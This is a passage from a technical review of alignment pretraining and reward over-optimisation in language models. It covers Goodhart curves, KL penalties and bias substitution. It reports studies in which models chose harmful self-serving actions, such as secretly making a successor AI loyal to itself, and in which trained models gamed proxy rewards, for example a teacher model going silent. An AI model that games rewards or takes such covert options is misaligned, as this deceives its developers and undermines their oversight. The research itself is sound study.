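The largest of these experiments changed only what the training text contained about AI systems. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens each. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, a filter removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the main pretraining text. The other two learned from ordinary text plus a small share (about 1%) of artificial documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems behaved well (for one model) or badly (for the other) in difficult situations.

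The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them harmful but useful to an AI system with goals of its own. For example, an AI system that designs its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to the current system. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action. The artificial documents covered the scenarios in the first column of results but not those in the second.

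| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| With documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| With documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. The good examples often described an AI system that considered a harmful action and rejected it, so they included the contrast missing from Maini's safest text. The improvement persisted after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on the good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. After this further training, the model pretrained on examples of AI behaving badly also did better than the ordinary one, similar to Li and colleagues' finding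 with toxic text.

Tice and colleagues measured a limited kind of behaviour, which of two described actions a model picks. This is closer to apparent than to actual quality. A model could learn from thousands of stories that the well-behaved option is the expected answer, and still act differently in a long task where nobody spells out the options. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are too weak for more realistic tests. They also didn't try reinforcement learning with checked rewards, which is now a standard part of training and could weaken the effect.

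Models trained with the good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven ability benchmarks. Part of the difference may be chance, because each run took about 20,000 hours on high-end graphics processors and the researchers could train each model only once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) expresses more confidence than its predecessor that the choice of pretraining text can build strong safeguards into a model, but warns that the experiments are expensive, error-prone and slow to give results.

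*Beyond Safe Data*, also from 2026, points out that a model can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into something harmful, so training it only on safe text might not be enough to make it safe. It proposes inserting short comments into the pretraining text at regular intervals, each assessing whether the preceding passage is safe. This made models with 1.7 billion parameters better at classifying text as safe or unsafe. Comments on whether the preceding claims are true would be more relevant to everyday quality, but somebody would have to check the claims first.

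### Labelling before training and scoring during it

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI safety, considers this line of work a major advance. In *The Best Way to Align an LLM* (2025) and the discussion that followed, he proposes that developers pretrain a model on clearly marked examples of good and bad behaviour and then prompt it for the good kind. He thinks this is less open to gaming than reinforcement learning.

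First, a grader in reinforcement learning has to score new outputs quickly and without human help, while training pushes the model towards outputs that the grader scores too highly. Someone labelling a fixed collection of text can take as long as necessary and ask people about difficult cases, and the text doesn't change in response to the labels.

The other reason is close to Steiner's case for rated text. A model trained on labelled examples imitates typical good ones, whereas reward training pushes the model towards the highest score.

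Suppose that 5% of a model's answers use a trick that always passes the grader, and that the other 95% are honest attempts that pass half the time. The trick then makes up about 9.5% of the answers that the grader labels "good", so a model trained to imitate those answers will use it about 9.5% of the time. If the developer repeats this process, using the same grader on each new model's answers, the trick's share rises to about 63% after five rounds and 98% after ten. Reward training without a penalty works in a similar way, because each update starts from outputs that previous updates have already shifted.

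The advantage depends on stopping after one round. It also shrinks if the reward training has a strong enough KL penalty, because training with that penalty and a strict yes-or-no reward ideally produces the same conditioned model that Dearnaley wants to get from labels. His argument is therefore strongest about training in practice, where graders score outputs they have never seen before and penalties are often weak.

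Labelling doesn't remove the grader's mistakes. In the example, the trick's share still nearly doubled in the first round, from 5% to 9.5%, and a model trained on the labels can't learn from them that those answers were bad. One reader of Dearnaley's work made the general point that a better proxy is still a proxy. Graders also influence some web text, since many site owners write to rank well in search engines and would presumably learn to write text that passes training filters.

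Another reader objected that some abilities may require reinforcement learning. For example, a developer who wants an AI system that can found a new kind of company and run it for years has no examples of success to label. Dearnaley replied that developers could start with assistants to human managers and collect examples from their work, or hope that a model generalises from easier tasks. The objection is serious because companies already use reinforcement learning to improve models at mathematics and are unlikely to give up those gains.

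The published comparisons don't settle which method is easier to game. Maini and colleagues compared their methods with fine-tuning on examples of refusals, not with reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left it out of their results because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in their setting.

### Training text written by other models

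A growing problem in choosing pretraining text is that language models wrote some of it, which could weaken the link between apparent and actual quality. In the earlier mixture, 80% of the encyclopaedia's articles were polished but only 20% of the content farm's, and polished articles were accurate 82% of the time and plain ones 58%. If the content farm starts using a language model to tidy its articles, and 80% of them become polished, both figures change to 70%. No article has become less accurate, but a model pretrained on the new mixture will learn that polish doesn't predict accuracy.

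Text from reward-trained models could have a stronger effect than text that has only been tidied. If reward training raised apparent quality more than actual quality, such a model's best-looking answers are less reliable than human texts that look equally good. Once people publish these answers, they become part of the best-looking training text for later models, where readers expect the highest quality. Suppose that, at some high level of polish, human texts are accurate 80% of the time and AI texts 70%, and that AI texts make up 30% of the total. A later model that imitates this mixture will be right 77% of the time at that level, before any reward training of its own.

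The same calculation can also give the opposite result. If the AI texts were 90% accurate, the later model would be right 83% of the time. In subjects where current models make fewer mistakes than the average website, their text could strengthen the link between apparent and actual quality. But many pages written with the same model may repeat the same mistake, whereas independent writers tend to make different ones. A false claim could then appear in so many places that a later model would treat it as well established.

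The size of the effect depends on the share of AI-written text at each level of apparent quality in the filtered training data, not on the share of web pages that AI systems wrote. A filter that favours fluent, well-organised writing may keep a larger fraction of the AI text than of the human text, so AI text could make up a larger share of the training data than of the web.

Some experiments in this section deliberately used AI-written text. Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite web pages into 100 billion tokens of text, and their models did about as well on standard benchmarks as models trained on the raw text. The artificial documents that Tice and colleagues added also came from language models. These results suggest that AI text written for a purpose needn't do much harm to a model's knowledge. Neither experiment compared how good the outputs looked with how good they were.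 The fine-tuning study by Gudibande and colleagues came closer by comparing human ratings with factual scores, but it didn't involve pretraining.

A direct test would pretrain two models on the same subjects, one on human pages and the other on those pages with some replaced by text from a reward-trained model. Graders would quickly score both models' answers, and experts would then check the answers in full, so that researchers could compare E[q | s] between the models at each score. None of the pretraining experiments described here did this. A third model, trained with the AI text labelled, would be a useful addition. In the two-source example, a label lets a model learn the reliability of each source separately, and the result with random strings suggests that even a meaningless label might be enough, as long as the developer can tell which pages to put it on.

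## How actual quality changes as a proxy reward is pushed harder

After a language model has learned from text, most developers train it further on a reward. To measure how this affects quality, researchers increase the optimisation pressure in steps and have a better judge grade the outputs at each step. Quality often rises at first and then falls, while the reward keeps rising.

### Summaries judged by people

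*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used RLHF, with comparisons from paid labellers, to train models to summarise Reddit posts. A KL penalty kept these models close to one that had only imitated human summaries. People preferred the summaries of a moderately trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-only model ten times as large. The trained models wrote longer summaries, which explains some of the gain, but correcting for length lowered their preference rates by only about five percentage points.

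With heavier training, the reward model's predictions of how much people would like the summaries kept rising, but people's actual preference for them rose for a while and then fell. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, concluded that developers need to balance the reward against distance from the imitating model. A participant in the online discussion *Learning to summarize with human feedback* noted that when the penalty on this distance had a very low weight, the model overfitted to the reward model and began to write bad summaries.

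These human judgements were a noisy measure of quality. The labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Plotting a whole curve this way takes many comparisons, because the differences between neighbouring points are small.

### A large reward model as the judge

To avoid the cost of human graders, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead in their 2022 study of over-optimisation. They treated its score, called the gold reward, as actual quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward, which the language model never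 trained on directly.

Two simple curves fitted the average gain in gold reward, R. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they are

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

R is measured in standard deviations of the gold reward. A larger α means faster improvement, and a larger β means the improvement wears off sooner. Both depend on the proxy, and their values for one formula don't apply to the other.

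The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero and the gain is α²/(4β). The gain returns to zero at d = α/β. The table uses the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Draws per prompt (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 1.20 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0.80 |
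| 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

With these values the peak is broad. Stopping at 150 draws or at 22,000 gives nearly the same quality as stopping at the ideal 1,400, and losing the whole gain would take more draws than anyone could run.

The slope of the curve for reinforcement learning is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β·d. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, with a gain of 1.8. The gain falls to zero at about 148 nats, which reinforcement learning can reach, unlike best-of-n. The KL divergence at this break-even point is e² (about 7.4) times that at the peak, compared with four times for best-of-n.

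Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory implied them. But they settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

Best-of-n leaves E[q | s] unchanged, so the fall means that answers with the very highest proxy scores were already worse, on average, than answers with somewhat lower scores. These top-scoring answers are so rare in ordinary samples that a developer could easily miss the problem before optimising.

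### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave better results. Under reinforcement learning, α was about the same for proxies of every size, while β fell steadily as proxy size increased. With a larger proxy, actual quality therefore improved about as fast at first but kept improving for longer.

Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of all sizes did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward considerably, while training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to it.

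Gao and colleagues found no sign that a larger language model exploits a proxy faster. A model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, though, and both models were weak by current standards.

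The most surprising result was that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence without measurably changing the gold reward. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. The next section covers theoretical reasons why a penalty can fail.

Developers can also collect new comparisons partway through and train a fresh reward model on them. Suppose that they cover a total distance d in k equal rounds. If every round follows the same curve from its own starting point, each adds (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and the total is

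R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Dividing the distance d into k rounds adds β·d·ln k to the gain. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, four rounds would give a gain of about 4.3, compared with 1.8 for one round. This is probably too optimistic, because smaller steps rely more on the start of the curve, where the formula doesn't hold.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model to exploit, but the language model's own probabilities still imply a reward. Rearranging the formula for the ideal result of penalised training gives this reward, for an output y, as b·ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt. DPO adjusts the probabilities directly until the implied reward agrees with the graders' choices.

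Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summaries. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven penalty weights, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the human ones. For all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the models moved further from the starting model. When the penalty was weak, the best results often came after training on a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. Quality fell less with IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and the rejected answer, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline.

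The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, but a curve like the one for best-of-n fitted them about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate more firmly than they support the logarithm in the formula.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that the comparisons don't cover. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, A, B and C, where one grader prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. If the starting model gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the new model also gives them equal probability. A model that writes A half the time and B half the time therefore has the same loss as one that writes each of them 1% of the time and C 98% of the time. Nothing in the data prevents training from producing a model that mostly writes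 C, however bad C is. In a small simulation, all three methods moved probability to sequences that the data didn't contain.

### Accurate judges that train worse writers

The evidence is mixed on whether developers should choose the reward model that agrees most often with trusted judgements on a test set. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence for it, since proxies with the same test loss seemed to hold up about equally well under optimisation, whatever their size. But among DPO models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between how accurately the implied reward predicted preferences and how good the model's summaries were.

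In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found cases in which training a model with a more accurate judge gave worse results. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on pairs of stories that Reddit users had voted on, then trained smaller judges to copy its verdicts. Some judges reasoned in writing before each verdict, and others gave the verdict at once. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size. But when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing models, the judges that answered at once led to a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons.

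In one such comparison, both judge and writer had 4 billion parameters. The writer trained by the reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501. At that point, a writer trained by a reasoning judge with no special training was slightly ahead, at 542. The writer trained by the judge that answered immediately reached 961.

The researchers had also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so written reasoning may not be the cause. A follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive. Even so, the results show why testing a judge on a fixed set of stories isn't enough. The judge's mistakes matter most on new stories of the kind the writer can learn to produce more often, which depends on the writer's abilities.

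### How far a set of comparisons can take a model

If optimisation eventually goes too far, developers need some way to set a limit in advance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate it to the number of comparisons behind the reward. They treat the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they prove that

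gain in gold reward ≤ σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, so it describes how much comparisons for some prompts help with others. The smaller of the two terms in the bracket sets the limit.

The KL divergence from the starting model, K, limits how far the average gold reward can rise. The starting model's choices are assumed not to depend on the gold reward. Raising the average of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ by Δ takes at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats of divergence, and shifting the whole distribution upwards achieves this minimum. A divergence of K nats therefore allows a gain of at most σ√(2K), so doubling this maximum takes four times the divergence. This explains why the gold reward in such experiments first rises roughly in line with √K.

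The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The developer knows nothing about any other answer, so choosing one gives an average result. The developer can do no better than pick the best of the 2pM known answers, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 ln N). The extra 1 in the formula allows for falling back on an average answer.

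Suppose σ is 1, p is 1% and M is 100,000. Then ln(1 + 2pM) is about 7.6, and the gain can't exceed 3.90, however large the KL budget. Doubling the comparisons to 200,000 raises this limit to 4.07, about 4%. Doubling the limit would take roughly 800 trillion comparisons. If the KL budget were 5 nats, the limit would be 3.16, and more comparisons wouldn't raise it.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, which labelled pairs of answers. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs. They then applied best-of-n sampling to new prompts, with up to 8,192 draws, and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached. The table shows how much of the variation in these peaks different formulas explained for the smallest proxy (1 is a perfect fit).

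| Peak gold reward grows with | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They hardly distinguish √(ln M) from ln M, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. For the larger proxies, √(ln M) fit significantly better when the labels had no noise. With realistic noise, which reversed about a third of the labels, √(ln M) still explained around 95% of the variation, but ln M did slightly better for the smallest proxy. On the fitted √(ln M) curve, the last doubling, from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons, accounts for only about a tenth of the improvement over the whole five-hundredfold increase.

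In all of these tests, the researchers left the language model's parameters unchanged. They selected among its answers, or reweighted them as ideal penalised training would, so they have yet to show that the formula holds for reinforcement learning.

Their practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The proof supports the first claim better than the second, since the bound levels off but never falls. The ideal proxy in the proof gives every answer its expected gold reward given the comparisons, which for an unfamiliar answer is the average. Optimising this proxy harder may stop helping, but it can't lower the expected gold reward. A real reward model may give an unfamiliar answer a very high score, which makes over-optimisation possible.

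### Why quality turns down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the downturn with geometry. It represents each way a system could behave as a point whose coordinates record how often the system takes each action in each situation. The achievable points form a solid with flat faces. A reward corresponds to a direction in this space, and behaviour further in that direction earns more. Training on the proxy moves the system in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then along the face.

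An example with invented numbers shows how pushing a proxy harder can lower actual quality. A writer divides at most 10 units of effort between accuracy and polish, starting with 2 units on each. Only accuracy matters, but the proxy is accuracy plus twice the polish. The writer follows the steepest increase in the proxy, adding two units of polish for each unit of accuracy. Both improve until accuracy is 4 and polish is 6, which raises the proxy from 6 to 16. All the effort is now in use, so the proxy can rise further only if polish replaces accuracy. The proxy peaks at 20, when polish is 10 and accuracy is 0.

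The angle between the two rewards determines what happens at the limit. In this example it is about 63 degrees. If the proxy instead counted accuracy twice and polish once, the angle would be about 27 degrees. The writer would reach the limit with 6 units of accuracy and 4 of polish, and further training would replace polish with accuracy until all 10 units went to accuracy. An angle below 90 degrees guarantees improvement only until training first reaches a limit. After that, quality can fall each time training changes direction.

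For a language model answering one prompt, each corner of the solid is a possible answer, and training reaches a face when it has driven some answer's probability to almost zero. Early on, training removes answers with very low proxy scores, most of which really are bad. Once the remaining answers all have high scores, the proxy's errors have more influence on which ones it removes next.

Karwowski and colleagues tried many combinations of true and proxy reward in small simulated worlds, such as a grid the system has to cross. In 19.3% of their experiments, actual quality rose and then fell as they pushed the proxy harder.

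They also derived a stopping rule for developers who can say how large the angle might be. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below its greatest possible rate times the sine of that angle. This prevented the downturn in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the simulated world. In the example with an angle of 27 degrees, the rule would stop the writer at 6 units of accuracy, although continuing would have led to 10. It stops there because a different true reward at the same angle from the proxy would have started to fall.

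### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO, quality still rose and then fell, and the correction may even have made the decline worse. Many developers respond to over-optimisation in this way, by looking for the feature that training has exaggerated, most often length, and removing it from the reward.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, showed that such a correction can push a model towards a different fault. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a reward model's score minus a penalty for every token, with four training runs each for no penalty, a moderate penalty and a strong one.

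| Measure | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the model also became more confident and much less accurate. The same training without the penalty changed neither stated confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice results would have thought the penalty had worked.

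The loss of caveats may explain the rise in confidence. Suppose a reward model gives an extra sentence 2 points for length and subtracts 1.5 if it expresses doubt. A one-sentence caveat then adds 0.5 points to the score, so training keeps it. If the developer removes the length bonus, the same caveat lowers the score by 1.5 points, so training drops it. The reward model was already biased against doubt, but its bias towards length hid this.

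The evidence for a shift towards confidence is weaker than the evidence for harm. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, which may be partly because shorter answers left the model less room to work things out. The share of answers that the model changed to please the user did not rise or fall significantly. The experiment used one small model and one reward model.

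Lamparth and colleagues also explain why the usual checks miss the problem. Researchers generally test a correction on a fixed collection of answers, where a method designed to remove the effect of length will appear to have removed it. The trained model then writes different answers, in which length, confidence and quality may be related differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed collection can show whether the correction will work in training, even if the true quality of every answer in it is known. For the proof, they construct four starting models for which the reward, the correction and every such score are identical. Training succeeds without side effects for one model and with a side effect for another. For the other two, it strengthens a different bias or removes something useful.

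A review of 30 published methods for correcting biases found none with enough reported results to show that it removed one bias without strengthening another. The review recommends optimising at least two different starting models against the corrected reward, then measuring the correctness, length, confidence and flattery of their new answers. This can detect a shift towards any of the measured faults, but a model may still develop one that nobody thought to measure.

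### What a gold model leaves out

Gold-model experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the model that labelled its training data. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the gap between the labels and what people actually want, which is the gap the robot hand exploited. The experiments can't reveal that gap because they use the gold model's scores as the standard for quality.

In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a small proxy chose among a language model's answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about tornadoes, with a gold reward of −0.34, a drop that looks like ordinary over-optimisation. The best of 30,000 was a description of potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Results for single questions are erratic,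 and the curves average over many of them, but averaging doesn't remove a mistake that the gold model makes consistently.

Proxies are trained on the gold model's labels, so they can copy its mistakes. When optimisation exploits a mistake that both models make, both rewards rise and the result looks like an improvement. Actual quality could then start to fall before the gold reward does. Gao and colleagues, like Raychev and colleagues, used proxy and gold models from the same family, which probably makes this risk greater than in the experiments of Aouad and colleagues, who used a Llama-based gold model with Qwen proxies.

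High agreement with people at the start doesn't remove this doubt. The gold model that Raychev and colleagues used ranked 79% of new story pairs in the same order as Reddit votes, but people had written those stories. The researchers say this doesn't establish whether people would agree with the gold model about stories from heavily optimised models. The summarisation experiment helps because people judged the optimised outputs directly and their preference still rose and then fell, although those people could also be mistaken.

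## Whether staying close to the pretrained model protects quality

The view that imitation makes apparent quality track actual quality relies on a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the starting model. In the ideal solution derived by Korbak and colleagues, training multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/b), where r is the output's reward and b is the strength of the penalty, so outputs with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. This doesn't protect quality if training moves the model towards rewards it rarely earned before, or if the starting model poorly represents human writing in unusual cases.

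### What happens without a penalty

In a separate experiment, Korbak and other researchers trained GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, to write code that compiles, meaning that the computer accepts it as correctly formed. Without a KL penalty, many more programs compiled, but they became much shorter and simpler, and much less like the compilable programs GPT-2 already wrote. With the penalty, fewer programs compiled than without it, but they were only slightly shorter than the original ones and stayed more like them.

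Shorter programs have fewer places for mistakes, so a model can easily increase this reward by writing less. The penalty limited this shortening, but training still fell short of the ideal solution. Because whether a program compiles depends only on its text, conditioning GPT-2 on success would produce only programs that compile, but the penalised model still wrote some that didn't.

Length is only a rough sign of actual quality. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measured quality more directly by using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Training without a penalty lowered their chatbot's true reward from 16.4 to 9.2, while training with a KL penalty raised it slightly, to 16.8. The 16.8 is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, and a developer can't observe the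 true reward.

### One very large error

A penalty is hard to set when the reward model makes a few very large errors. In the earlier example of a million ordinary sentences with rewards from 0 to 100, one faulty sentence scored 100,000. The table shows the ideal result of penalised training at several penalty weights.

| Penalty weight b | Faulty sentence's share of outputs | Best ordinary sentence compared with the worst |
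|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.01% | 0.5% more likely |
| 10,000 | 2% | 1% more likely |
| 5,000 | 99.8% | 2% more likely |
| 100 | almost 100% | 2.7 times as likely |

Training has a useful effect on the ordinary sentences only at weights of about 100 or less, and at those weights the model writes the faulty sentence almost every time.

If the developer caps all rewards at 100, a weight of 20 raises the average reward from 50 to about 81, and only about five outputs in a million are the faulty sentence. But a cap can also introduce errors. For example, a program that trades shares should distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one, but a capped reward may be the same for both.

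*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar difficulty in practice. With a fixed penalty per token, the penalty stopped restraining the model once it found a strategy with a high enough reward. When the researchers raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the model never began to improve. They replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on total KL divergence.

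A limit doesn't necessarily exclude the faulty sentence either. Making it 1% of all outputs raises the average reward from 50 to about 1,050, but adds only 0.08 nats of divergence from the pretrained model, because the other 99% of the model's behaviour stays the same.

### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treat the proxy reward as actual quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as x grows, the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than e^(−cx) for every positive c. If the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some model reaches the target within the limit.

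The proof uses a high reward threshold t and raises the share of outputs that score above it to c/t, for some constant c. Each of these outputs scores more than t, so the average reward rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence from the pretrained model is about (c/t)·ln(1/p), where p is the original share of such outputs. If the reward distribution is heavy-tailed, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises.

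The table compares a heavy-tailed reward that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ and a light-tailed one that exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ. In every row, the change raises the average reward by about 15 in the heavy-tailed case and 10 in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold | New share of outputs above it | KL cost, heavy tail (nats) | KL cost, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
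| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

If actual quality has light tails, a very small divergence can hardly change its average. The proxy reward can then rise without limit while average quality stays about the same. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the average answer needn't get worse. In the last row, 99.9% of the outputs come from the same distribution as before. Unless the remaining 0.1% are dangerous, the only harm is that training hasn't improved quality.

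The theorem proves that such models exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together under an ordinary penalty, so quality could still improve. They are more worried about developers who adjust the penalty to hold the divergence at a fixed target. The model can then use its limited divergence either to give better answers or to exploit the reward more. Once exploitation supplies most of the reward, giving up some quality lowers the reward only slightly and leaves more divergence for exploitation.

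### What tests of reward models found

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, so their tails were light. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to interpret because of one outlier.

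Sampling can miss very rare outputs, so the researchers also searched for strings that Starling scored as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. Making it 1% of the output would add about 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of all possible strings, and light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors without proving them. On this evidence, the assumption behind catastrophic Goodhart didn't hold for these two models.

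Light tails guarantee good results only under further assumptions. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty eventually raises average quality without limit if quality has no upper limit and if quality and error are light-tailed and independent. They acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate independence.

In one of their examples, quality is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A grader judges very good and very bad answers perfectly, but makes normal errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 on answers whose quality is between −1 and 1. Expected quality falls from about 0.88 at a score of 2 to 0.45 at a score of 3 and 0.33 at a score of 5, because nearly all the highest scores belong to middling answers that the grader overrated.

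This may explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall under optimisation even though the reward models tested by Kwa and colleagues had light tails. Kwa and colleagues suggest that answers with large errors may also have features that people dislike. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors.

### A base model is only an approximation of people

The penalty measures distance from a model that imitates people, not from the people. Cohen and colleagues point out that a trained model close to the imitator can still be far from the people it imitates. Suppose real teachers never answer their students with silence, and a base model imitating them does so in one conversation in 22,000. The base model is an excellent imitation, with a divergence of less than 0.0001 nats measured from the teachers to the model. A trained model that is always silent is only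 10 nats from the base model but infinitely far from the teachers, because it does something they never do.

A careful predictor gives some probability to behaviour it has never seen, especially in unfamiliar situations, where it can't rule much out. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that predicts human behaviour well, another makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then predicts reward-maximising actions. Both programs fit the data from before the event equally well, so their relative weight depends only on the difference in length. If the second is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the first one's weight, and a trained model can switch to the reward-maximising behaviour while adding at most about 14 nats of KL divergence from the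 predictor.

More training data doesn't change this penalty. It helps only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. No real language model is an ideal predictor of this kind, and the danger also depends on whether the reward-maximising behaviour is harmful.

They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open model that was close to the state of the art at the time. One copy played a teacher and another a student. The teacher's reward was how positive a small classifier judged the student's replies to be. With divergence limited to 20 nats for a whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few turns, after which silence was the natural continuation and added almost no divergence.

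With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher was less consistently silent, but GPT-3.5 still picked the untrained teacher's transcript over its own in 85% of comparisons. With a limit of 20 nats, the figure was 89%. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations looks like the trained teachers' transcripts. They conclude that the trained model was exploiting a difference between Mixtral and the people Mixtral had learned from.

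Sentiment is a crude reward, and a reward model trained on human preferences would probably have given silence a low score. The experiment still exposes a gap in the case for imitation. Ideal training with a penalty for moving away from the base model preserves E[q | s] for that model's outputs, but these include strange ones that people hardly ever produce, and a reader's experience of human writing is little help in judging those.

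As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic base model. It keeps every explanation of human behaviour that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. If three explanations put an action at 20%, 5% and 0%, the pessimistic model puts it at 0%. The probabilities then add to less than one, and the model uses the remainder to ask a person for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, any trained model within 10 nats of the pessimistic model is also within 10 nats of the people being imitated. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and even the ideal one would sometimes ask for help instead of acting.

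### Small changes over many steps

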